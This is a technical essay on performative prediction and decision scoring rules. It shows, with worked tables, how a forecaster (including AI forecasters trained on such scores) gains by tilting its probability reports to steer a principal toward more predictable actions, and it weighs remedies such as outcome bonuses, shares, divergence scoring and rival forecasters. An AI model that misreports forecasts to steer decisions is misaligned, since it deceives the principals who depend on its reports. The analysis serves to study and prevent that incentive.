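Economists call this logistic choice. The number β sets how steeply the principal responds. With reports of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the principal takes B 38 per cent of the time if β is 2 and 8 per cent of the time if β is 10. As β grows, logistic choice approaches the max rule. It can also describe a principal who never randomizes but weighs considerations that the forecaster cannot see. The principal in Hudson's simulations uses softmax, which extends the formula to more than two actions.

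### Why a small tilt pays

The forecaster's expected score is now an average over both actions:

π(G(q_B) − d(q_B, r_B)) + (1 − π)(G(q_A) − d(q_A, r_A)).

Take Othman and Sandholm's chances again, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, with the Brier rule and β = 2. Suppose the forecaster reports honestly on A and raises its report for B. The table gives the effects in thousandths of a Brier point.

| B raised by | Gain from more choices of B | Cost of the false report | Net |
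|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 0.04 | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 2.39 | 2.66 | −0.27 |

Doubling the tilt roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the expected scoring penalty. The same happens under any smooth strictly proper rule, because the expected score is flat at its maximum, which is the honest report. *Who has the best probabilities?* makes this point about honest mistakes. A small error causes no first-order loss, and the second derivative of G determines the penalty. For a report r close to the belief q, the divergence is about ½G″(q)(r − q)².

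The forecaster has an incentive to tilt its reports unless the score gap is zero. The solar and wind plants from the first section, with chances of 2/3 and 2/5, give it no reason to lie under the max rule. Under logistic choice with β = 2, it maximizes its expected score by reporting solar about 0.007 too high and wind about 0.011 too low. This tilt happens to help the company because it favors solar, which is the better plant.

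### The size of the best tilt

Raising B by a small amount x increases the chance of B by about βπ(1 − π)x, and each unit of that chance is worth the score gap. The false report costs ½G″(q_B)x², but only if the principal takes B, so its expected cost is π times that. The forecaster stops when a further increase in x would cost as much as it gains. The same reasoning applies to lowering A, and the best tilts are approximately:

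- B is raised by β(1 − π) × score gap / G″(q_B)
- A is lowered by βπ × score gap / G″(q_A)

Here π is the chance of B under honest reports. Each tilt depends on the chance of the *other* action, because lying about an action reduces the forecaster's expected score only slightly if the principal probably won't take it. With several actions and softmax, the tilt for each action is β times its G minus the average G of the principal's choices, divided by the curvature G″, or β(G − average G)/G″. The forecaster makes every action with an above-average G look better than it is and makes the rest look worse.

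Multiplying the scoring rule by a constant multiplies the score gap and the curvature by the same factor, so the tilt stays the same. A principal who pays ten times as much per point therefore gets the same false report.

The shape of the scoring rule matters. With two outcomes, the curvature is 2 for the Brier rule, 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log rule and 1/G³ for the spherical rule.

| Chance of success | Log | Brier | Spherical |
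|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 5.33 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 2 | 1.03 |

The next table compares the approximate tilts with the exact ones, found by maximizing the full expected score. It uses chances of 0.5 and 0.25, β = 2, and the score gaps calculated earlier.

| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| B raised by, approximate | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
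| B raised by, exact | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| A lowered by, approximate | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| A lowered by, exact | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Under the Brier rule, these tilts raise the chance of B from 37.8 to 40.7 per cent. The principal's chance of success falls from 40.6 to 39.8 per cent, and the forecaster gains 0.0009 points.

The rules differ much more when the predictable action is nearly certain to fail. Suppose the company is choosing between the solar plant, which has a 2/3 chance of success, and the tidal plant, which has a 0.02 chance, and β is only 1. The forecaster's best report for the tidal plant is about 0.03 under the log rule, 0.08 under the Brier rule and 0.12 under the spherical rule. The log rule curves steeply near zero, which keeps the tilt small in absolute terms, but 0.03 is still about 50% above the true probability.

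### Overconfident and underconfident errors

The approximation treats an error in either direction as equally costly. That is exact for the Brier rule, but Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the other two rules treat the directions differently. Of two reports equally far from the truth, the log rule gives the better expected score to the less confident one, and the spherical rule to the more confident one. If the true chance is 0.7, for example, the expected penalties are:

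| Report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (underconfident) | 0.0216 | 0.0100 | 0.0127 |
| 0.8 (overconfident) | 0.0282 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 |

When a forecaster overstates the chance of success for an action that will probably fail, it moves its report towards one half, which makes the report underconfident. The spherical rule penalizes underconfidence more than overconfidence, which helps to explain why the exact tilt for B is 0.043 rather than 0.051. A forecaster that understates a chance just above one half is also underconfident, at least until its report passes one half.

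Machete compares honest forecasters who make mistakes, and suggests choosing a scoring rule based on whether too much or too little confidence would do more harm. This is weak protection against a forecaster that steers the decision, because the direction of its tilt depends on which action has the higher G.

### When the principal responds steeply

The approximate tilts assume that a small change in the reports is best. At β = 10, they would have the forecaster raise B by 0.289 and lower A by only 0.024. The exact optimum under the Brier rule is quite different:

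| β | Best report for A | Best report for B | Chance of B, honest | Chance of B, steered | Success, honest | Success, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.287 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.406 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.324 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.433 | 0.407 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.454 | 0.277 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.481 | 0.260 |

As β rises past about 5.8, the best report for A drops abruptly from about 0.44 to zero, even though the principal's response is smooth. By reporting zero for A, the forecaster would lose 0.25 Brier points if the principal took A. But at β = 10, the principal has only a 4 per cent chance of taking A after that report, so the expected loss is about 0.01.

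Misreporting A also gives the forecaster a reason to make A look even worse, because it would now score badly if the principal took A. Hudson found the same feedback in training runs, as a later section describes.

Under the log rule, the forecaster can't report zero for A while the principal might still take A, because it would risk a score of minus infinity. At β = 10, its best report for A is about 0.06, which is low enough that the principal takes B 95 per cent of the time.

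When advice is honest, a principal does better by responding more steeply, because it takes the better action more often. With this forecaster, the principal gains a little as β rises from 2 to 4, then loses heavily between 4 and 6. It would need to know the score gap to find a safe β, but it cannot trust the forecasts that would reveal the gap.

### A single forecast that changes its own outcome

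Oesterheld and colleagues study a related problem in which a single forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts, as in their bank-run example. Let f(r) be the chance of the event after a report of r. A report is honest if f(r) = r.

A table of forecasts conditional on actions has exactly one correct version, whereas a single forecast had three honest values in the bank-run example and none in Boeken and colleagues' epidemic. However, the principal always scores a single forecast, but scores a forecast about an action only if it takes that action. Oesterheld and colleagues can therefore limit the error in a single forecast in a way that is impossible for a forecast about an action the principal rarely takes.

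With two outcomes, the expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). Setting its slope to zero gives

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only where f′ is zero, meaning the forecast has no influence at that point, or where G is flat, which under a symmetric rule happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no honest report is optimal, except possibly one that gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

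Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error follows from the same equation. Let L be the largest slope of f, so that moving the forecast by one point moves the true chance by at most L points. The error is then at most L times the largest absolute value of G′/G″. This gives a bound of 0.5L for the Brier rule, about 0.22L for the log rule, and L for the spherical rule. Oesterheld and colleagues report 0.707L and 0.316L for the Brier and log rules because they measure the distance between whole probability vectors, which is √2 times the difference between the single probabilities used here. The bounds for the Brier and log rules are tight for slopes up to one half.

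The errors can be large. Suppose the only honest forecast is 60 per cent, and raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by five. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by announcing that the event is certain. The true chance then rises to 80 per cent, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.20, compared with −0.24 for the honest forecast.

### Audits do not restore honesty

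A principal might try to deter misreporting by checking forecasts and fining the forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses this for a single forecast with two outcomes. In one of its models, the true chance starts at p and moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. If p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the best report under the Brier rule is about 0.767.

An audit with an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the report and p reduces this tilt from 0.067 to 0.025. A fine ten times larger still leaves a tilt of 0.004. Chan proves that no fine of this kind makes honesty optimal under any strictly proper rule, unless the starting chance is 0, ½ or 1. Small tilts still pay because the expected fine, like the loss in score, is proportional to the square of a small lie. The audit also requires somebody to find out the true probability, which Chan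 acknowledges may be unrealistic.

Chan also compares how far the three rules push the best report from the truth. In the drift model, no rule keeps the report closest to the truth at every starting chance. In a second model, a very confident forecast pushes the chance back towards one half, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The forecaster then understates the chance of likely events, and its reports are closer to the truth under the Brier and spherical rules than under the log rule. A principal who doesn't know how people will react therefore has little basis for choosing among the rules.

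### Exponential rules and their price

The error depends on G′/G″, so a designer can shrink it by choosing a G that curves sharply relative to its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use G(r) proportional to e^(Kr), for which G′/G″ is 1/K at every report. The error is then at most L/K, so the designer can make it arbitrarily small by raising K.

The drawback is that the stakes vary hugely with the true chance. If L is 0.5 and the designer wants errors of at most one percentage point, K has to be 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 270,000 times as large when the true chance is 75 per cent as when it is 50 per cent. A human expert would be paid a great deal for precision in one range and almost nothing in another, and an AI model trained this way might predict poorly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with a comparable guarantee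 has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Exponential rules don't guarantee honest forecasts for every action either. Suppose the chances are the same 0.5 and 0.25, with β = 2 and K = 10. An exponential G rises with the chance of success, so the forecaster now gains when the principal takes the better action, A. It reports A's chance almost honestly and B's as zero, which improves the principal's choice but misinforms the principal about B.

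With three or more outcomes, even the guarantee for a single forecast no longer holds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given L, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and that for small L this error is at least proportional to L.

The proof treats G as the height of a landscape. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and contour lines join forecasts with equal G. Because G is convex, each contour surrounds a region without dents. Some contour surrounds a circle of a fixed size and touches it, so the contour cannot bend sharply near that point. The forecaster can therefore move its report a short way along the contour without much changing the direction in which the score rises. If that sideways move shifts the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains more from the shift than it loses from the false report. With two outcomes,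 all forecasts lie on a line, so the forecaster cannot move sideways.

### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the Brier rule to see how large the error typically is. They generated 1,000 random linear responses to the forecast and computed the best report for each, abandoning 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by the same amount. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

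The errors were usually far below the bound based on L alone, with an average shortfall of 0.40. The error was only moderately correlated with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31), and somewhat more with the honest forecast's distance from equal probabilities (0.41). The responses were random and linear, so 0.100 is a rough indication of scale, not an estimate for any real forecast.

A forecaster can have a large influence on an event and still make only a small error. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the only honest forecast is 80 per cent, but the true chance falls almost point for point as the forecast is lowered. If the forecaster reports zero, the true chance falls to 2.4 per cent. The report is wrong by only 2.4 points, and its expected Brier score is −0.024, compared with −0.16 for the honest forecast. An observer comparing the forecast with the outcome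 would find it almost perfectly accurate, although it had lowered the chance of the event by more than 77 points compared with the honest forecast.

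## How large a payment for good outcomes cancels the incentive?

With two outcomes, a one-point bonus for success is enough to cancel the incentive under the Brier and spherical rules, but no finite bonus is enough under the log rule. With three or more outcomes, no bonus removes the incentive in every case under any of these rules. The principal then has to stop rewarding most kinds of accuracy, or know in advance that its options differ in value by some minimum amount.

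### Adding a bonus to the Brier rule

Suppose the principal pays the usual score plus λ points if the action succeeds. The rule stays strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note for any added payment that depends only on the outcome, but the expected score of an honest forecast changes from G(p) to G(p) + λp. The incentive to favor actions that are certain to fail therefore comes from the symmetry of the standard rules, not from their properness.

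Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule is the Brier score with λ = 1. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² after a success and −r² after a failure, and an honest forecaster expects

−p(1 − p) + p = p².

With the payment included, the expected score is p², which always rises with p, as the max rule requires. In the paper's example, the action with a 0.5 chance of success now has an expected score of 0.25 and the one with a 0.25 chance has 0.0625, so the forecaster and the principal both prefer the first action.

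For other values of λ, the Brier rule's G becomes p² − (1 − λ)p. The forecaster gains by steering from the best action, with chance M, to the worst, with chance m, when M + m is less than 1 − λ, whereas without a bonus the limit was 1. A bonus below 1 is therefore enough for some lists of actions. Any bonus above 0.25 is enough for Othman and Sandholm's pair, and any bonus above 0.1 for the hospital, where the chances of survival were 0.8 and 0.1. But a principal who doesn't know the chances needs λ = 1 to be safe with every list.

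A partial bonus works better with longer lists of actions. If the chances of a good outcome for k actions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the bonus reduces the probability of a conflict from 1/2 to (1 − λ)ᵏ/2. With λ = 0.5, the probability is 1/8 for two actions and 1/2,048 for ten.

### Why the log rule needs an unlimited bonus

A bonus of λ adds λ to the slope of G everywhere. For G to rise over the whole range, λ must at least offset the steepest downward slope, which is at p = 0 because G is convex. That slope is −1 under the Brier and spherical rules, so both need λ = 1. The full Brier rule doubles every difference, so it needs λ = 2. Under the log rule, the slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no lower limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough.

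| Chance of success | Brier, λ = 1 | Spherical, λ = 1 | Log, λ = 1 | Log, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.006 | −0.225 | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 1.041 | −0.312 | −0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.207 | −0.193 | 0.307 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 1.541 | 0.188 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The values in the log columns fall and then rise as the chance of success increases. They are lowest at a chance of 1/(1 + e^λ), and between two actions below that chance, the forecaster still prefers the one more likely to fail. An action that is certain to fail scores zero, so the forecaster prefers it to any action with a negative G.

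| Bonus λ | G is lowest at a chance of | A certain failure beats any chance below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

With λ = 1, an adviser scored by the log rule would have the company cancel a project with a 60 per cent chance of profit. With λ = 2, it would recommend that project but still cancel one with a 30 per cent chance. The principal can remove the remaining incentive if it knows that every action has at least some minimum chance f of profit, because a bonus of λ = ln((1 − f)/f) is then enough. This is 4.6 points for a minimum of 1 per cent and 6.9 for a minimum of 0.1 per cent.

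Whether the bonus cancels the incentive depends only on its ratio to the accuracy payment. A principal who pays $1,000 per Brier point needs a $1,000 bonus, and one who pays $10 per point needs a $10 bonus. The same is true for language models whose developers reward correct answers plus a confidence score.

A bonus larger than the minimum gives some protection against a forecaster with other interests. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster expects (M − m)(M + m + λ − 1) more from the best action than from the worst. If M = 0.3 and m = 0.02, the difference is 0.09 with λ = 1 and 0.37 with λ = 2. A side payment worth 0.1 points for choosing the worst action would therefore change the forecaster's advice with λ = 1 but not with λ = 2. The principal can also create such a side interest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a forecaster who gains from whatever its report authorises,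 and finds that the best approval rule for the principal makes the accuracy score improper.

### A bonus does not make gradual decisions honest

These thresholds apply to the max rule. If the principal responds gradually, any score gap still leads to tilted reports, and a bonus usually changes the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

In the earlier example, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, logistic choice and β = 2, the best reports under the plain Brier rule were 0.475 and 0.287. With λ = 1 they are about 0.56 and 0.10. The principal now takes the better action 71 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent under honest reports, and its chance of success is 42.8 per cent instead of 40.6. But both forecasts are further from the truth than without the bonus, because the score gap is three times as large and now favours the better action. This suits a principal who wants only a good decision,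 but leaves one who also needs to know the risks worse informed.

With λ = 0.25, the two actions in this example have the same G and the forecaster reports both honestly. But to choose that value, the principal would already have to know the sum of the two chances.

### Bonuses as shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a general theory of such payments. In their model, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the principal follows the recommendation. They call a payment scheme proper if the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the principal and predicting its outcome honestly. They prove that every proper scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, each of which pays, say, $1 per unit of utility.

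Othman and Sandholm's rule fits this description. Suppose a share pays one point if the action succeeds. An expert who reports r receives 2r shares and pays r² points for them, so the price per share rises as the expert buys more, reaching q/2 after q shares. An expert who thinks the solar plant has a probability p = 2/3 of making a profit values each share at 2/3 of a point, and so stops at 4/3 shares, which reveals that belief. Those shares cost 4/9 of a point and are worth 8/9 on average, so the expected gain is 4/9, or p².

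The plain Brier rule gives an expert who reports r a total of 2r − 1 shares. This number is negative when r is below one half, so the expert has sold the project short and profits if it fails. The largest short position is one share, and a bonus of λ = 1 cancels it by giving the expert one share. Under the log rule, the short position has no size limit, so no finite bonus can always cancel it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a ban on short positions also applies with several experts, if each expert's private information could support any view of the actions.

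Treating the report as a purchase of shares also shows how a bonus affects an expert who dislikes risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral agent may not be proper for a risk-averse one. Under the Brier rule with λ = 1, success never pays less than failure, whatever the expert reports, so any expert who likes money still prefers the action more likely to succeed. But risk aversion distorts the forecast. Suppose an expert values money by its logarithm and has savings worth only one point. If it believes the chance of success is 2/3, its best report is about 0.47, because buying fewer shares is safer. The principal can correct this by adjusting the payments to the expert's attitude to risk, but only if it knows that attitude.

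### Only the expected utility can be bought

A bonus for good outcomes combined with an ordinary accuracy score can cancel the incentive when only two outcomes are possible, because the chance of success then fully describes an action. This fails with three or more outcomes, because two actions can have the same expected utility but quite different outcome probabilities.

The company from the earlier example values a profit at 1, breaking even at 0 and a loss at −1, and can cancel its project to break even. Suppose going ahead brings a 51 per cent chance of profit and a 49 per cent chance of loss. Going ahead is then worth 0.02 more on average than cancelling, but its expected full Brier score under honest reporting is 0.4998 lower. If the principal adds λ times its utility to the score, the forecaster supports the project only when λ is above about 25. If the chance of profit is 50.1 per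 cent, λ must be above about 250. For any fixed λ, there are projects worth pursuing whose expected value is so close to zero that the forecaster still prefers cancelling.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme avoids this. Apart from edge cases, a proper scheme can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about its variance or the probability of a particular outcome. Suppose a scheme paid an honest expert more for recommending cancellation than for recommending a project with even chances of profit and loss, though both have an expected utility of zero. Raising the chance of profit very slightly would make the project the better choice but hardly change its expected payment, so the expert would still recommend cancelling. The scheme must therefore pay the same for both options and for every mixture of them. G is then flat between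 them instead of strictly convex, so the expert can describe one as a mixture of the two without lowering their expected payment.

The payment for good outcomes must also be proportional to the principal's own utility. In an earlier example, the principal valued money by its square root and so preferred a sure $40,000 to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. An expert paid a fixed percentage of the money would recommend the gamble, because it is worth $50,000 on average. For the two to agree, this payment must be proportional to the square root of the money.

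In Chen and colleagues' recommendation scheme, a single expert names an action, predicts its result, and is paid for the prediction under a scoring rule. They show that a rule can lead the expert to recommend the principal's preferred action exactly when some convex function of the outcome probabilities, with a supporting line at every point, ranks actions as the principal does. The principal uses that function as G. Expected utility qualifies because it is linear in the probabilities, and the simplest case is paying the expert a percentage of the profit. If the function is strictly convex, the expert must also predict honestly to maximize its expected score.

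With two outcomes, p² is strictly convex and ranks actions by their chance of success, so Othman and Sandholm's rule is one of these schemes. With more outcomes, a principal who maximizes expected utility is indifferent among all the distributions along certain lines. A strictly convex function cannot be constant along a line, so it cannot match this principal's preferences. The full Brier score plus λ times utility has a strictly convex G, but it suits a principal who would give up some utility for a more predictable result.

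### A small payment for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues recover a full honest forecast for the chosen action by assuming that near-ties do not occur. They scale the principal's utility to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the principal knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ. The forecaster's score is then

utility of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score,

where the accuracy score is strictly proper and also lies between 0 and 1. Steering to a worse action loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy, so it never pays. Once the best action is settled, only an honest forecast for it maximizes the second term.

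Suppose the company can go ahead, with a 70 per cent chance of profit and a 30 per cent chance of loss, or cancel and break even. A profit is worth 1, breaking even 0.5 and a loss 0. The accuracy score is the full Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Go ahead | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Expected accuracy score | 0.79 | 1 |
| Total with Δ = 0.1 | 0.779 | 0.6 |
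| Total with both terms weighted equally | 1.49 | 1.5 |

The forecaster recommends going ahead when Δ is 0.1, but would narrowly prefer to cancel if accuracy counted as much as utility.

Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know such a gap when deciding whether to take a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. This is the least certain part of the scheme, since a principal who asks for advice often doesn't know how far apart its options are. A wrong guess does limited damage, though, because the accuracy term is never worth more than Δ. The forecaster will therefore not steer to an action whose expected utility is more than Δ below the best.

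A small Δ also makes accuracy worth little. With Δ = 0.1, an expert who reports a 60 per cent chance of profit instead of 70 loses 0.001 points, a thousandth of the difference between a profit and a loss. If an accurate forecast takes work, the expert may not do that work.

### What the principal has to pay and know

If the expert already has its information, even a trillionth of the profit gives it a reason to recommend the best action. The share has to be larger when the expert must spend money or effort to learn anything. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract with the smallest worst-case loss when the principal doesn't know what the information costs. With one expert, that contract pays half of the gain. Suppose the information is worth $1 million to the principal. If the expert could have got it for nothing, the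 principal gives away $500,000 unnecessarily. If it costs slightly more than $500,000, the expert doesn't acquire it, and the principal misses a net gain of almost $500,000. Paying for forecasts as well can't reduce this worst-case loss.

A fixed share doesn't reward accurate forecasts, but it does direct the expert's research towards the decision. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an expert might instead study something that won't affect the decision. Suppose the company will build the new reactor whatever the expert learns about its design, and the design is equally likely to give it a 95 or a 5 per cent chance of profit. Learning which chance is correct raises the expert's expected score from 0.25 to 0.4525. Finding a site that raised the chance of profit from 50 to 60 per cent would raise the score only to 0.36. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only schemes that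 reward the best recommendation without ever making irrelevant research more attractive than relevant research.

Shares also have practical limits. An expert with a share of a loss owes the principal money, and may be unable to pay or may withdraw to avoid paying. Shares also cost the principal more when there are several experts. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study forecasters who could sabotage the event they predict, and find that removing the incentive to do so can cost the principal on the order of n times as much with n forecasters as with one.

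Hudson objects to the whole approach because the principal has to specify a utility function, which is difficult when the outcomes are varied and the forecaster is a powerful AI system. This is a minor problem with two outcomes, because a principal who follows the max rule has already specified which one counts as success. It is more serious with many outcomes, but even then the principal does not need to value every outcome in advance. The principal can choose an action by comparing the forecasts and then rate only the outcome that occurs.

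If the principal rates the outcome afterwards, the payment depends on how well the principal can judge that outcome. Suppose one plant has a 70 per cent chance of success, and another has a 50 per cent chance but half of its failures go unnoticed. The second will appear to succeed 75 per cent of the time, so a forecaster paid a bonus for success prefers it. Hudson adds that an outcome might change what the principal values or its ability to report it. A high rating would then no longer show that the action was good.

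The principal can avoid part of this problem when its action doesn't affect the uncertain event. For the outdoor concert, it can pay an adviser according to how well the recommended day would have turned out, because it will see the weather on both days. *Beyond Self-Resolution* calls this a decision-value score and notes that it works whether or not the principal follows the advice. The principal still has to say how much more a dry concert is worth than a wet one.

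## Does scoring against a benchmark, a rival or a random draw remove the incentive?

Subtracting a benchmark from the score can cancel the reward for predictability, but the forecaster may then gain by steering the principal towards whichever action the benchmark misjudges most. Scoring two forecasters against each other avoids this problem if both know the same facts. The principal can also remove the incentive by choosing actions at random and weighting the scores, but it must then sometimes take an action it believes is bad.

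When the principal takes action a, the forecaster's expected score is G(pₐ) − d(pₐ, rₐ). The forecaster gains from steering the principal because G differs between actions. A remedy must either remove G from the score or prevent the forecaster from influencing it, while keeping the divergence d, which gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly.

### Subtracting the outcome's own uncertainty

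Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster by the divergence alone, which under the Brier rule is (pₐ − rₐ)². An honest forecaster then expects zero penalty whether the outcome is a coin toss or a certainty. The principal can't calculate this penalty directly because it doesn't know pₐ, and if it did, it wouldn't need a forecaster. But it can estimate the divergence if it takes the same action several times.

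Suppose the principal takes an action n times and a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeed. The estimated penalty for a report of r is

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first term alone is too large on average, because p̂ varies randomly around the true probability p. Its average is (p − r)² + p(1 − p)/n. The second term averages p(1 − p)/n, so subtracting it leaves the divergence, (p − r)². If the principal takes several actions, it weights each action's estimate by the number of times it took that action.

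A single estimate of the penalty can be negative, although the divergence itself is never negative. With a report of 0.25 and four results, the estimate is −0.0625 after one success, −0.021 after two and 0.1875 after three.

With only one result, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula works either. The penalty can then take only two values, one for success and one for failure, so its average is a straight line in p and can't match the curve of the divergence (p − r)² for every p. Two results are enough, and the estimate then simplifies to (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r), where each y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table applies this estimate to honest reports on Othman and Sandholm's two actions.

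| Two results | Penalty, report of 0.5 | Probability | Penalty, report of 0.25 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 25% | 0.5625 | 6.25% |
| One succeeds | −0.25 | 50% | −0.1875 | 37.5% |
| Both fail | 0.25 | 25% | 0.0625 | 56.25% |
| Average | 0 | | 0 | |

The forecaster used to gain 0.0625 by steering to the second action, and now gains nothing.

If a principal skips the correction and compares the forecast with the observed frequency, the penalty still contains p(1 − p)/n, so 1/n of the original incentive remains. In simulations with up to 46 results, Boeken and colleagues confirm that the uncorrected estimate is biased in small samples and the corrected one is not.

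They also give an estimator for numerical outcomes under the energy score, which uses the average distance between pairs of results to measure how unpredictable the outcome was. For the log and spherical rules, no fixed number of results gives an exactly unbiased estimate, because the average of any formula based on n results is a polynomial in p, and neither rule's divergence is a polynomial.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, however the principal uses the forecasts, divergence scoring makes an honest table one of the forecaster's best reports, and that every best report is honest about the actions the principal might take. Under the contrived decision rule with the 0.4 thresholds, the false report now receives a penalty of 0.0225 and gains nothing. The method also works for a single forecast that changes its own outcome, as long as some correct forecast exists. In the bank-run example,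 forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all receive a penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer prefers the extremes.

The forecaster becomes indifferent to the decision. If it reports 0.2 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the worse one, its expected penalty is still zero, so a small outside interest in the worse action would be enough to make it lie.

### When the results are not independent

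The estimator relies on the two results being independent. If they are correlated, the average of (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r) is the divergence plus their covariance. Suppose the company builds two plants that will both be profitable if the government grants a subsidy and both lose money if it doesn't. If the chance of a subsidy is 50%, the covariance is 0.25, and an honest forecaster expects the same penalty as under the ordinary Brier rule, so the incentive to steer away from these plants returns in full.

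A forecaster's ignorance has a similar effect. An honest forecaster expected a Brier penalty of 0.25 for the new reactor, of which 0.2025 came from not knowing whether the design was sound. Two reactors of this design share its strengths or flaws, so even if their results are otherwise independent, divergence scoring removes only the 0.0475 that comes from chance. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, which avoids this problem. A forecaster who doesn't know them has a reason to steer towards familiar actions.

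### Paying for improvement on the previous forecast

A market scoring rule uses the previous trader's forecast as the benchmark. If that forecast is b for the chosen action, the trader's expected payment is

[G(p) − d(p, r)] − [G(p) − d(p, b)] = d(p, b) − d(p, r).

G cancels, but the trader then gains by steering to the action on which the market is most wrong, as an earlier section showed.

In the solar and wind example from Chen and colleagues, the last trader steers the company to solar by reporting that wind has no chance of profit. On the full Brier scale, changing the solar forecast from 2/3 to an honest 1/3 loses the trader 2/3 of a point if solar makes a profit and gains 2/3 if it makes a loss, so the expected payment is

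(1/3)(−2/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 2/9.

The trader may even steer towards a less predictable action. Suppose the market gives two actions success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the trader agrees about the first but believes the second should be 0.5. By reporting 0.4 and 0.5, the trader gets the second action chosen and expects to earn 0.09 on the one-number Brier scale. An honest report would get the first action chosen and earn the trader nothing. The misreport therefore lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5.

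Lying is riskier for a trader who isn't the last to trade. After the false report on wind, a second trader with the same beliefs could restore wind's forecast to 2/5. The company would then choose wind, the second trader would expect to earn 0.32, and the first would expect to lose 0.32 for moving the forecast to zero. Chen and colleagues point out that even in an ordinary prediction market, a trader who can trade more than once may mislead others in order to profit from correcting them later.

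A principal with a single forecaster could supply its own benchmark. Using 50 per cent for every action would achieve nothing, because a symmetric rule gives that forecast the same score whether the action succeeds or fails, so subtracting it only changes the forecaster's score by a constant. Past success rates for each kind of action make a better benchmark. If every benchmark is within five percentage points of the forecaster's belief, steering can gain at most 0.0025 Brier points. But the forecaster also earns at most that much for an honest report, so it has little reason to do any research.

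### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson uses a second forecaster as the benchmark. Each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's, or minus the average of the others' scores if there are more than two. With two forecasters, both report at the same time and their net scores sum to zero. If they report r and s for the chosen action, the first expects a net score of d(p, s) − d(p, r). G cancels because both forecasters face the same outcome.

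This is the formula for a market trader with the rival's report in place of the previous forecast. The difference is that the rival is also trying to be accurate. A forecaster who is honest about every action has a divergence of zero whichever action the principal takes, so its expected score can't be negative. Every forecaster can secure at least zero in this way and the scores sum to zero, so in any equilibrium they all expect exactly zero. (In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.)

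The principal also needs a way to combine conflicting reports. In Hudson's main theorem, the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose two forecasters know that the chances are 0.5 and 0.25, and the principal scores them with the Brier rule.

- If both are honest, the principal takes the first action and each expects zero.
- If one reports 0.2 for the first action, the other's 0.5 still gets it chosen, and the liar expects to lose 0.09.
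- If both report 0.2 for the first action, the principal takes the second, but either forecaster could gain 0.09 by going back to 0.5.
- If both report 0.6 for the second action, the principal takes it, but either could gain 0.1225 by reporting an honest 0.25, since the other's 0.6 would still get it chosen.

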